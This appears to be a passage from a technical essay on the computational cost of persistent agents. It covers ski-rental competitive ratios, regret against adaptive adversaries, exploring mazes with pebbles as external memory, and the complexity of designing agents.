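A fair comparison includes other ways of saving work. The robot could run each search only when it first needs it, then store the result. If its customers live at only 200 of the junctions, this takes at most 2 million operations rather than 10 million. Sunehag therefore compares complete plans for the future, including storage and the work of deciding what to keep. An agent that doesn't know how many tasks lie ahead can't simply apply the formula, as the next section discusses.

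If an agent uses a resource less and less often, maintaining it eventually takes more computation than it saves. Suppose the table helps only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In 1,000 rounds it helps ten times and saves 1.2 million operations, but its upkeep takes 20 million.

### What the measures depend on

Sunehag's quantities have definite values only after someone chooses a system boundary, a reference computer and a rule for counting work. Some of these choices can change the values enormously.

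A robot's notes can be work-reducing information if the system's boundary includes its notebook. Otherwise, they are an outside resource, though reading them still takes work. Similarly, when a program around a language model writes prompts and checks answers, the prompts are outside help if the system is only the model, but writing them is part of the work if the system includes the program. Sunehag proposes fixing the boundary before comparing systems, which makes the comparison consistent but doesn't settle which boundary to use.

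The choice of reference computer matters because it determines C, which limits how long a hint can be in a measurement of depth. Switching to another universal computer changes C by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore. But in the search for a secret string, each extra bit of hint halves the work, so a change of 20 bits in C would change the depth by a factor of about a million. C is also uncomputable in general, like algorithmic complexity. Least work and grasp avoid both problems because the researcher chooses the hint length.

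The rule for counting work affects even the comparison of growth rates. The shortcut for the row of cells takes about T steps because the machine moves along its tape one cell at a time, whereas a computer that can jump to any memory address reads only two cells. The count of 190 trials at the depot likewise leaves out any thinking the manager does between trials.

A system can also have an excellent grasp of many tasks just because it stores a table of answers. Sunehag distinguishes how widely a stored component helps from whether it contains answers or a method, and you can't tell which one it contains from the amount of work it saves.

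It's much easier to show that a system can do something with a given amount of work than to show that it can't do it with less. One successful run gives an upper bound on the least work needed. Proving that less work wouldn't be enough requires ruling out every other permitted input, and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary strings of up to 100 bits. Sunehag can give exact values for the row of cells because the system accepts no hints, and for the secret string because the search method is simple.

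Even an exact value applies only to one system in one state. A system that tried strings in the opposite order would find the string of all ones on its first test, while the original system needs 2ⁿ tests. Showing that a task takes a lot of work for every possible system would require a lower bound of the kind that nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

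## Worst-case guarantees when inputs arrive over time

In the previous section, the delivery robot's table of distances took 100 rounds to save as much computation as the robot had used to build it. But suppose the owner may end the robot's contract on any day without notice. Then the robot doesn't know how many rounds it will make when it decides whether to build the table.

The robot has to respond to each input before it sees the next, so the worst case has to range over whole sequences of inputs rather than single strings. If the robot's actions also affect later inputs, the worst case has to range over environments.

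The guarantees in this section measure how much worse an agent performs because it doesn't know the future. Most of them allow the agent unlimited computing time, so they complement T(n) rather than replace it.

### Renting or buying

The robot's decision is an example of the ski rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for B units, and doesn't know how many days, D, the season will last. For the robot, a day's rent corresponds to the 100,000 operations it wastes on a round without the table, and B is 100. A skier who knew D would pay the smaller of D and B.

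A sensible rule is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. If the season ends before day B, the skier has paid D, which is the least possible. Otherwise the skier has paid (B − 1) + B = 2B − 1, whereas buying on the first day would have cost B. The ratio of these two costs is 2 − 1/B, or 1.99 for the robot.

*Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) notes that no deterministic rule can beat this ratio. To see why, suppose a rule buys on day k, and an adversary who knows the rule ends the season that evening. The skier has paid k − 1 + B. If k ≤ B, the best possible cost was k, and the ratio is

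(k − 1 + B)/k = 1 + (B − 1)/k ≥ 2 − 1/B.

If k is greater than B, the best possible cost is B and the ratio is at least 2. If the skier never buys, the ratio grows without limit.

An algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest ratio between its cost on a sequence of inputs and the cost of the best plan made with full knowledge of that sequence. Like amortised cost, it covers the whole sequence rather than a single step.

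A skier who buys at a random time can do better, as long as the adversary fixes the length of the season without seeing the random choice. Suppose that skis cost 1 unit to buy and rent builds up continuously at 1 unit per unit of time. The best strategy, which Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) describe in *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, is to buy before time t with probability (eᵗ − 1)/(e − 1), for t up to 1. The expected cost of a season of length t ≤ 1 is then

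∫₀ᵗ (1 + x) eˣ/(e − 1) dx + t × (1 − (eᵗ − 1)/(e − 1)) = t × e/(e − 1).

The integral covers skiers who have already bought, and the other term covers those still renting. The ratio is e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for every season length, so the adversary cannot raise it by changing the length.

### A state that is costly to change

Unlike the skier, who makes one irreversible decision, a persistent agent makes many decisions, and each can leave it in a state that raises or lowers the cost of later tasks. Borodin, Linial and Saks (1992), in *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System*, model this situation with n states and a cost of moving between each pair. This cost is the same in both directions, and going through a third state never reduces it. Each task also has a processing cost that depends on the state. When a task arrives, the algorithm may change state before processing it.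 An algorithm has ratio w if its total cost never exceeds w times the best possible cost by more than a constant.

Suppose a robot can run on wheels or tracks, and swapping them takes ten minutes. Mud delays it on wheels, and cobbles delay it on tracks. A simple rule is to keep the current set until it has caused ten minutes of delay, and then swap. In each full cycle from wheels to tracks and back, the robot loses 20 minutes to delays and 20 to swaps. Even a planner who knew the terrain in advance would lose at least ten minutes over the same period, either by swapping or by keeping one set and accepting all its delays. The rule therefore loses at most four times as much time as the best plan made in advance.

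Borodin and colleagues prove that the best deterministic ratio is exactly 2n − 1, whatever the moving costs, so the robot could achieve 3. For the lower bound, they imagine a "cruel taskmaster" who always sends a task with a tiny cost in the algorithm's current state and no cost in any other. They in effect compare the algorithm with 2n − 1 planners who know the future, one starting in the algorithm's state and two in every other state.

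While the algorithm stays in a state, only the planner in that state incurs a cost, and that cost equals the algorithm's. When the algorithm moves from state i to state j, one of the two planners in j moves to i at the same cost. This leaves one planner in the algorithm's new state and two in every other state, as before. The planners' total cost therefore equals the algorithm's, so the planner with the lowest cost incurs at most 1/(2n − 1) of the algorithm's cost.

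This guarantee is very weak for an agent with many states. A machine with 20 on-off settings has 2²⁰ states, so its ratio is over two million. Random choices make the ratio much lower. If all changes of state cost the same, Borodin and colleagues show that the best randomised ratio is between H and 2H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For this machine, that is between about 14 and 29. *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture Is False!* (Bubeck, Coester and Rabani, 2022) proves that when changes of state have certain other costs, even the best randomised ratio grows as the square of log n, which refuted a long-standing conjecture.

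Borodin and colleagues call the deterministic bound "unduly pessimistic" because their taskmaster may send any task. Suppose three couriers serve a town with 1,000 addresses, and each task is an address that one of them must visit. The couriers can stand at three different addresses in about 166 million ways, so 2n − 1 is about 332 million. But Bubeck and colleagues report that the best deterministic ratio for k couriers is between k and 2k − 1 in every town with more than k addresses, so the best ratio for three couriers is at most 5.

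### Regret and opponents that react

The cruel taskmaster chooses tasks based on what the algorithm does, and the planners then face those same tasks. If the algorithm had behaved like one of the planners, the taskmaster would have sent different tasks. Regret, the usual measure for agents that learn as they go, has the same problem.

In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of k actions and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the lowest total it could have had by picking the same action every round, with each action's loss in each round held fixed. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. EXP3, a standard algorithm, has expected regret of at most √(7Tk ln k), even if an adversary chooses the losses. With two actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 3,100, or 0.003 per round.

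Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. Regret then compares the learner's moves with other moves it could have made, but assumes the adversary would still respond to the original ones, which is impossible.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how misleading this can be. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates with tit for tat for 100 rounds earns 300 points. Defecting every time would have earned 400 if tit for tat's moves were held fixed, so the cooperator's regret is 100. A player who always defects earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 103. Cooperating every time against those same moves by tit for tat would have earned 3, so the defector's regret is zero, even though the defector earned about a third as much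 as the cooperator.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had really played another way from the start. Let X₁, …, Xₜ be the learner's actions up to round t, and let fₜ be the loss in that round, which may depend on all of them. The two measures are

ordinary regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min_y E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

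policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min_y Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

In the example, the cooperator's policy regret is zero and the defector's is 197 points.

A learner can keep policy regret low if the adversary remembers only the last m moves. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average. Policy regret then grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. With two actions and a million rounds, they recommend blocks of about 47 rounds. Against tit for tat, a block of cooperation that long earns at least 138 points and a block of defection at most 50, so the learner can discover that cooperation earns more.

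Against an adversary with unlimited memory, no learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T. Every learner has some action y that it plays first with a probability p greater than zero. The adversary can set the loss to 0 in the first round and, in every later round, to 1 if the learner's first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then p(T − 1), whereas always playing some other action would have given a loss of 0. If there are two actions, one of them has p of at least 1/2, so the adversary can make the expected loss at least (T − 1)/2. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect the loss.

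### Two doors

The adversary in this proof sets a trap. Hutter gives a similar example without an adversary. An agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other, and the agent can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two worlds.

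Over m steps, an agent that knew which world it was in would earn m. Any deterministic agent that doesn't know earns m in one world and nothing in the other. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected reward of m/2 in both worlds. But if there are 1,000 doors and only one is good, even choosing at random guarantees an expected reward of only m/1,000.

If we judge deterministic agents by their worst result over both worlds, they all score zero. A sophisticated planner does no better than a machine that always turns left, however much computing power it has. A pure worst case over environments is therefore little help in choosing which agent to build.

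Looking for a policy that no other policy equals everywhere and beats somewhere doesn't help either, because every policy, even an absurd one, passes this test when the comparison covers all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows this by constructing a "buddy environment" for each policy, which rewards that policy and punishes others for departing from it.

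Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. Choosing the bad door then counts as one mistake, which seems fair to an agent that had no way of knowing better. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to measures that forgive past errors, because an agent behind the bad door counts as successful from then on. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Hutter's count is reasonable for judging how well an agent uses its information, but not for deciding whether the agent is safe to deploy.

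### Predicting every simple sequence

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that worst cases are demanding even when there are no traps and the agent's outputs change nothing. A predictor with unlimited time, memory and data reads a sequence of bits generated by some program and guesses each bit before seeing it. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Complexity is again the length of the shortest program.

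For any predictor, we can write a program that runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every bit of the program's output sequence wrong. The program needs only a few more instructions than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Reversing a bit takes almost no time, so Legg's argument still works for measures of complexity that include running time.

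A predictor with complexity only slightly above n is enough. Legg describes one that stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever, which takes about n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced the next bit, then predicts the bit given by one whose earlier output matches the sequence so far.

A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. The difficulty comes from requiring success on all sequences up to a given complexity.

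A simple program can also become a complex predictor by taking in data. *Paradigms for computation* describes a short program that reads the first part of its input as the code of a learning algorithm, then runs it. An adversary who hasn't seen that code can't work out the predictor's guesses and contradict them. The essay adds that language models avoid Legg's limit in this way, because they become very complicated during training. The relevant complexity for a persistent agent is therefore that of its program and internal state together, and the state may contain far more information than the code its designer wrote.

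### Assuming more about the inputs

Average-case analysis replaces the maximum over inputs with an average over a probability distribution. Suppose the robot knows that half of all contracts last 10 rounds and half last 1,000. It can work without the table for 10 rounds and build it only if there is an eleventh. In units of 100,000 operations, this takes 10 for a short contract and 110 for a long one, or 60 on average. With perfect foresight, the average would be 55. But if contracts start to end after 11 rounds, the robot uses 110 units when it could have used 11.

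The same risk arises with running times. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes on the order of n log n steps on average to sort a list of n items if every initial order is equally likely, but n² in the worst case. An already sorted list is a worst case for a simple version that compares everything with the first item, and such lists are common in practice. Using a distribution of inputs also doesn't help if the proof allows any distribution, as in the AI-by-Learning argument.

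Weaker assumptions can still help. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) shows that a skier who knows only the average length of a season can improve on the ratio of 1.58. If the average is a fifth of B, the ratio is about 1.14. Cardas and colleagues instead assume that a signal arrives at a uniformly random moment in the season. In the robot's case, this could be an inspection that takes place once during every contract. The robot does well with the following rule:

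- If the inspection comes in about the first 11 rounds, never build the table.
- If it comes later but before about round 37, build the table at round 100.
- If it hasn't come by about round 37, build the table at once.

The expected cost is at most about 1.49 times the best possible, and no deterministic rule can achieve a ratio below about 1.478. The adversary can still choose any contract length but can't control when the inspection happens.

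Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, lets an adversary choose the input and then adds a little random noise to it. If σ is the amount of noise and g is random, the smoothed running time is

max { E[t(w + σg)] : w is an input of size n }.

With no noise this is the ordinary worst case, and with a lot of noise it is close to an average case. Spielman and Teng used it to explain why the simplex method, which finds the best plan under constraints such as limits on weight and time, is usually fast in practice. Some constructed inputs make common versions of the method take exponentially many steps, but Spielman and Teng proved that for one version the smoothed number of steps is polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. The noise assumption suits measured quantities such as travel times better than logical rules, where changing one symbol can change the whole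 problem. It also doesn't remove traps, since the bad door is about as bad after a tiny change to every reward.

Another approach is to exclude worlds with traps. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, require that an agent can recover from any first k actions. If it then learned which environment it was in, it could catch up with an agent that had acted well throughout, except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. A small town meets this condition if a robot can drive back from anywhere in it within an hour. An endless road with rewards only at the start does not, because a robot that has gone k steps down it needs another k steps to return. For any list of environments that meet the condition, finite or infinite, Ryabko and Hutter prove that a single policy achieves the best possible long-run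 average reward in all of them. The policy acts on one hypothesis about the world and keeps testing others under which it could earn more reward.

An agent that may face traps can ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an agent must either ask a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, the agent can ask less and less often if how the mentor acts is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen.

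Their 2025 paper with Liévano-Karim extends this result to earning high reward. Its agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, and both its average regret relative to the mentor and how often it asks the mentor fall to zero, though perhaps very slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe a state, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/22). Ignoring constant factors, the bound takes 10²² steps to fall to a tenth.

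### Reasons to keep the worst case

Borodin and colleagues chose a worst-case measure because it requires no assumptions about how likely different futures are. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) makes the same point about regret bounds, which can hold even when an adversary chooses the payoffs.

This matters especially for agents, because their behaviour affects the data used to estimate a distribution. A robot that has always avoided the old town has no statistics about its streets, but a new policy may send it there every day. Other people may also change their behaviour in response to the robot's. If the owner pays for the robot's computing by the operation, a rival who wants to run up the bill and learns that the robot builds its table at round 11 can cancel his orders just after that. Waiting until round 100 to build the table never costs more than 1.99 times the lowest possible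 amount, whatever the rival knows.

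## Using the environment as memory

So far the delivery robot has kept what it learned in its own memory. It could also chalk arrows on street corners and read them on later visits. Computer scientists have proved how much internal memory such marks can save a robot exploring an unfamiliar place. Whether the marks also make the robot simpler depends on whether they count as part of it.

### Two pebbles in a maze

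A maze here is a finite, connected set of squares on a grid. The robot has a compass, sees only which ways are open, and has to visit every square. Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s that no robot with a fixed number of internal states can do this in every maze. A designer could build a robot with the right list of moves for any one maze, so the theorem only rules out a single robot that works in all of them.

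The underlying difficulty is that a robot with finitely many states ends up repeating its moves, which is easiest to see on an endless grid. *Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles* (2023) uses this in a short proof. Far from any wall, all squares look the same, so a robot with s states must return to an earlier state within s moves, and it then repeats the same moves forever. If each repetition takes it three squares east and one north, it keeps going in that direction and sees only a narrow strip.

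A robot can use pebbles as memory by dropping them, recognising them and picking them up again. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, recount how the number of pebbles known to suffice for exploring mazes fell from five to four, and then to two in a 1978 proof by Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen. *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths* (1981) ruled out the remaining case of a single pebble.

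Two pebbles are enough because the distance between them can serve as a counter. If they are 57 squares apart, the robot has stored the number 57 without using any internal memory. But the robot has to walk to read or change the number. According to *Tile Reconfiguration by a Finite Automaton* (2025), a robot with a built-in counter explores a maze of n squares in on the order of n² steps, while one with two pebbles takes on the order of n³. For 1,000 squares, ignoring constant factors, that is a million steps compared with a billion. These figures are for the best published methods for mazes with holes, though nobody has shown that they are the best possible.

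*Algorithms for maze searching* points out that the robot is certain to find any object it can recognise, yet has no map even at the end. Visiting every square therefore takes much less memory than remembering where the squares are.

### Towns without a compass

In a general graph, the robot has no compass, and all junctions with the same number of exits look alike. It can tell only how the exits are numbered and which one it came in by. Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues prove in *Graph exploration by a finite automaton* that for every robot with K states, there is a graph of at most K + 1 junctions that it can't explore. A robot that can explore every graph of up to n junctions must therefore have at least n states, which takes log₂ n bits of memory. For a million junctions, that is 20 bits. Omer Reingold found a method that needs only a constant multiple of log n bits, so the bound is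 tight up to a constant factor.

Disser and colleagues show that a robot with pebbles can explore a town of any size using a constant amount of internal memory. In a town with n junctions, it needs on the order of log log n pebbles. Going from a million junctions to a trillion raises log₂ log₂ n only from 4.3 to 5.3. A robot with more internal memory, even (log n)^0.99 bits, still needs on the order of log log n pebbles.

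### How a pebble's position stores information

Disser and colleagues illustrate their method with four pebbles that store 12 bits. It works as follows:

1. The robot leaves a marker at its starting point and follows a fixed route that passes at least eight different junctions and returns to the start. It numbers the first eight from 0 to 7 in the order in which it reaches them.
2. A pebble on one of these junctions stores three bits. At junction 5, for example, it stores 101, which is 5 in binary. Four pebbles store 12 bits.
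3. To read a pebble, the robot goes back to the start and counts junctions until it finds the pebble.
4. To change a bit, it moves the pebble. Changing 101 to 111 means moving it two places forward, to junction 7.

Counting is hard because the route may pass the same junction several times. To check whether a junction is new, the robot drops a spare pebble there, returns to the start and follows the route again until it reaches the pebble. If it reaches the pebble in fewer steps than before, it had already visited that junction.

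The robot also has to take this memory with it when it explores further. It reads each pebble's number, carries the pebble to a new starting point and puts it at the same number on a new route. Even with this walking, the total number of moves is polynomial in n.

So few pebbles are enough because each batch doubles the robot's memory. With m bits, the robot can follow a route through a number of junctions that grows exponentially with m, and a fixed number of pebbles on that route can store 2m bits. The robot can then follow a longer route, where another batch stores 4m bits. Five doublings turn one bit into 32, and about log₂ log₂ n doublings turn it into log₂ n. The robot doesn't need to know n in advance, because if a route has fewer different junctions than expected, the robot has seen the whole town and can stop.

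In a town with a million junctions, the position of a single pebble could in principle store almost 20 bits. But a robot that can only count to eight can't read that many bits from it, so it has to build up its memory in stages.

To show that fewer pebbles won't do, Disser and colleagues construct traps. For any team of k robots with s states each, they build a graph with on the order of s^(2^(5k)) junctions that the team can't fully explore. A team that explores every town of n junctions must have a larger trap than that, so, apart from a constant,

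log n ≤ 2^(5k) × log s.

If s is fixed, k has to grow at least in proportion to log log n. An extra robot can do anything a pebble can, so the bound also applies to pebbles.

### Simon's ant

An agent can also use information in the world that it didn't put there. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes around a pebble and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Drawn on paper, its path looks irregular and is hard to describe. Simon attributes this complexity to the beach and adds that another small creature with the same home might follow a very similar path.

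In terms of algorithmic complexity, the ant's path has no short description on its own, but it may have one given a map of the beach and a few rules, such as "if the slope is steep, climb at an angle". A complicated path is therefore weak evidence that the agent is complicated. Simon treats this as an empirical hypothesis, which one can test by building a machine that follows such rules and comparing its behaviour with the ant's.

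The simple rules have drawbacks. Simon notes that it's easy to trap the ant into long detours, and Budach's theorem implies that every finite robot without pebbles has some maze it can't fully explore.

### Turning shapes on the screen

People sometimes act on the world to save mental work. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call an action epistemic if its main function is to reduce the memory, number of steps or risk of error involved in a mental computation. Examples include putting a key in a shoe as a reminder and roughly sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something. Kirsh and Maglio compare the sorting to amortised cost.

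They looked for such actions in Tetris, where a player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. They recorded every keystroke, tested how quickly players could turn shapes in their heads, and wrote a program that plans each placement before moving. A shape with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average if players turn it only to place it. Players averaged more turns than that, and occasionally started turning a shape within 100 milliseconds, before all of it was visible.

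In Tetris, a keystroke can turn a shape by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated from pilot tests with three players that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. The tests timed whole responses, including looking at two shapes and pressing a button, so the difference in turning time alone may be smaller. In about 1% of drops, players moved the shape to the wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count columns. When experts did this, the shape dropped about 20 squares on average, compared with about 16 in ordinary drops, and it's harder to judge the column from higher up.

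These findings don't show that the extra moves are worth making. In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003) asked 15 students to judge whether a shape would fit a gap. The students took 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without one. Their "capacity", roughly the chance of finishing in the next instant if they hadn't finished yet, rose by about 38% with the preview. The researchers found that this increase was larger than the percentage of a trial's length needed for two keystrokes, one to turn the shape and one to correct it.

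But the two percentages measure different things. A preview saved 145 milliseconds. Keystrokes in Kirsh and Maglio's data were about 250 milliseconds apart on average, so two take about 500, and even at the shortest interval they take 150. The extra turns may therefore save time only when players make them while they would otherwise be waiting.

Researchers also disagree about whether players use such moves more or less as they improve. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, studied 173 games by 59 players with a much wider range of skill. The best players made very few epistemic moves by any of the study's five criteria. By the two most lenient criteria, such moves became more common among early learners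 and then declined.

Destefano and colleagues had expected a decline, because practice makes mental processing faster. They argue that a player who moves a shape right and then left may have changed plans. They also argue that turning a half-hidden shape doesn't replace mental work, since thinking can't reveal the hidden part. Their data are better evidence about experts, but don't rule out that epistemic moves help beginners learn.

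### Where the agent ends

Disser and colleagues count only a robot's internal states as its memory and leave out the pebbles. They also show how a robot can replace each bit of internal memory with a pebble, which stands for 1 if the robot is carrying it and 0 if it isn't. After every move, the robot has to go back for the pebbles it left behind, so it walks each stretch up to three times. For a robot with 1,024 states, the exchange looks like this:

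| | Without pebbles | With pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 1,024 | 6 |
| Extra pebbles | 0 | 10 |
| Moves for a 1,000-step walk | 1,000 | up to 3,000 |

If only internal states count, the second robot is much simpler than the first, with about 2.6 bits of memory instead of 10. But Disser and colleagues show that a pebble can be modelled as another robot with two states, "carried" and "dropped". For teams, they add up the memory of all the robots. By that count, the second robot and its pebbles have about 12.6 bits, which makes them more complex than the first robot. The ranking therefore depends on the system boundary, which determines which parts of the world belong to the agent.

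Neither count includes the pebbles' positions, which hold most of the information in the numbered-route method. The positions of four pebbles in a town of a million junctions can store about 80 bits. A fair comparison therefore has to list the robot's internal memory, the marks, and the work of writing and reading them.

This work still has to be done after the boundary is moved, as with the robot's notebook in an earlier section. Sunehag notes that an AI agent that saves its results in files has to find them again, which limits what else it can do with the same amount of work.

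Keeping marks intact can also take work, since rain may wash off the robot's chalk. *Graph Exploration* (Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel, 2024) describes a method that works even if pebbles unpredictably become invisible, as long as at least one never does.

Sometimes an agent relies on memory that another agent has set up in the environment. In *Traversing Eulerian Mazes* (Bhatt et al., 2002), one robot leaves a pebble at one exit of every junction. A simpler robot can then follow the pebbles through the whole maze, moving them as it goes, and when it stops they are back in their original positions. The second robot's size alone understates what this traversal requires, because it leaves out the first robot and the pebbles, whose number grows with the maze.

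The boundary between agent and environment also matters for claims about people. Simon extends the hypothesis about the ant to human thinking, but counts a person's long-term memory as part of the environment. This makes it much easier to call a person simple, because everything the person has learned then belongs to the environment. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers moved the boundary the other way with the extended-mind thesis, which holds that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind.

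### The agent and its world as one machine

A sceptic could say that a robot with pebbles is just a computer that keeps its memory on the floor. A Turing machine is also a finite control that moves along a tape and marks it. If the system's boundary includes the whole town, the robot and the town together form an ordinary machine.

An ordinary computer can simulate the robot, the streets and the pebbles with little work per move, which limits what marks can achieve. If a robot could solve an NP-complete problem in polynomially many moves by arranging pebbles in a town that is easy to construct, P would equal NP. A town with the answers already written on its walls could help more, but someone would have had to work them out beforehand.

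An engineer can't use the objection to decide how much memory to put in the robot, because the engineer builds only the robot, not the town. Memory outside the robot also can't always replace memory inside it. Disser and colleagues report that in towns with one-way streets, a robot needs internal memory on the order of n log Δ bits, where n is the number of junctions and Δ is the largest number of exits at any junction. For 1,000 junctions with up to four exits each, that is about 2,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. This holds even if the robot has n identical pebbles. As Devismes and colleagues point out, a robot in such a town can't simply retrace its steps, so it may have no quick way back to a pebble it has dropped.

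## The cost of designing and adapting an agent

An engineer who can't rebuild the town has to find a robot that works in the town as it is. The agents in earlier sections often needed little computation to run because someone had already found the right rules or stored the right table. Finding the rules or the table may be intractable even when using them is easy. This is the most serious objection to the idea that agents avoid intractability by being well adapted to their surroundings.

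Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* that designing an agent can be intractable even if the finished agent is trivial to run. In a construction like theirs, a robot rolls down a corridor past 300 switches and sets each one on or off. A door at the end opens if the settings satisfy a certain logical formula. A robot with the right list of settings only has to look up one entry per switch. But finding that list among the 2³⁰⁰ possible ones means finding a satisfying assignment for the formula, which is NP-hard.

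### The agent design problem

Michael Wooldridge introduced the agent design problem in 2000 and developed it with Paul Dunne. An instance consists of

- a finite set of states, including a starting state,
- a finite set of actions,
- a program τ that reads everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, and lists the states that may follow,
- a limit b on the number of actions, and
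- a set of goal states.

The question is whether there is an agent that reaches a goal state within b actions, whatever the environment does. In another version, the agent must avoid a set of bad states.

An environment is deterministic if τ always lists at most one next state. An environment is history-dependent if the next state can depend on earlier events as well as the current state and action. Laurence and colleagues give the example of an environment that never allows the same action twice.

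The difficulty of the problem depends on both properties, on the limit b, and on whether the agent can remember the past or reacts only to the current state:

| Environment | Limit on actions | Agent with full memory | Purely reactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent, not deterministic | b | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| History-dependent, deterministic | b | NP-complete | NP-complete |
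| Not history-dependent | b | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| History-dependent | none | undecidable | undecidable |

The problem in the last row is undecidable because an environment can run any program, one step per action, and open a door when the program halts. Deciding whether an agent can get through the door would then solve the halting problem.

Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy that begin with "is there a u such that, for every v". For a reactive agent, u is a table with one action for each state, and v is a possible sequence of responses from the environment.

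Memory makes design harder. Suppose a customer says yes or no after the robot sets each switch, and the formula includes the customer's answers. If the robot remembers the answers, its second setting can depend on the first answer, its third on the first two, and so on. The engineer must then ask, "Is there a first setting such that, for every answer, there is a second setting such that, for every answer…", and long alternations like this are typical of PSPACE. A robot that reacts only to the switch in front of it sets that switch the same way whatever the customer has said, so the engineer has to find one list of settings that works for every sequence of answers.

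A reactive robot is easier to design than one with memory, but there may be no reactive robot that always succeeds. If the door opens only when the second setting matches the customer's first answer, a robot with memory can copy the answer, but every reactive robot sometimes fails because it can't remember what the customer said.

Laurence and colleagues show that the complexity results for reactive agents also hold for agents with enough memory to react to the last k states, for any fixed k. They get the same results for "oblivious" agents, which ignore the state and choose each action based only on how many they have already taken, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer.

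### Three states and two actions

Designing an agent remains PSPACE-complete even with only three states and two actions, as Stewart proves in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*. Because τ can depend on the whole history, a "state" here is more like an observation than a full description of the world. Over 100 steps, three observations and two actions allow about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ histories, and τ can treat each differently.

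If the options are reduced further, to two states with one of them the goal, the robot learns along the way only that it hasn't finished. Its plan is therefore just a list of actions, and the problem is NP-complete. If there are three states but only one action, the engineer has nothing to design but must still check that every run succeeds, which is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true under every assignment.

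Stewart also considers agents that have to avoid bad outcomes for up to 2ᵇ steps. The problem is then complete for the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Rewiring a robot's reflexes

These environments are very general, so the hardness might come from the strange worlds that τ can describe. *Ignorance is Bliss* (Wareham, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) therefore studies a simple robot on an unchanging map of squares. The robot has a subsumption architecture, a design introduced by Rodney Brooks in 1986 that uses layers of reflexes instead of a central planner.

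Each layer has a trigger condition, such as "there is grass in view but no water", and moves the robot one square north, south, east or west when the condition is true. The layers have a fixed order, and a link lets a higher layer block or replace the output of a lower one. The adaptation problem is as follows:

- **Input:** a map, a robot that can't get from every free square to every other, a library of spare layers, and two numbers, l and s.
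- **Output:** a robot that can make all these journeys, obtained by adding at most l layers from the library and adding or deleting at most s links, or a report that no such robot exists.

In a second version, the engineer designs the new layers instead of taking them from a library. Both versions are NP-hard, even if l is zero and only the links can change. Ten layers form 45 pairs, and each pair can have no link, a blocking link or a replacing link, so there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to wire them. Worlds with moving obstacles or hidden squares include these simple maps as special cases, so adaptation is at least as hard there.

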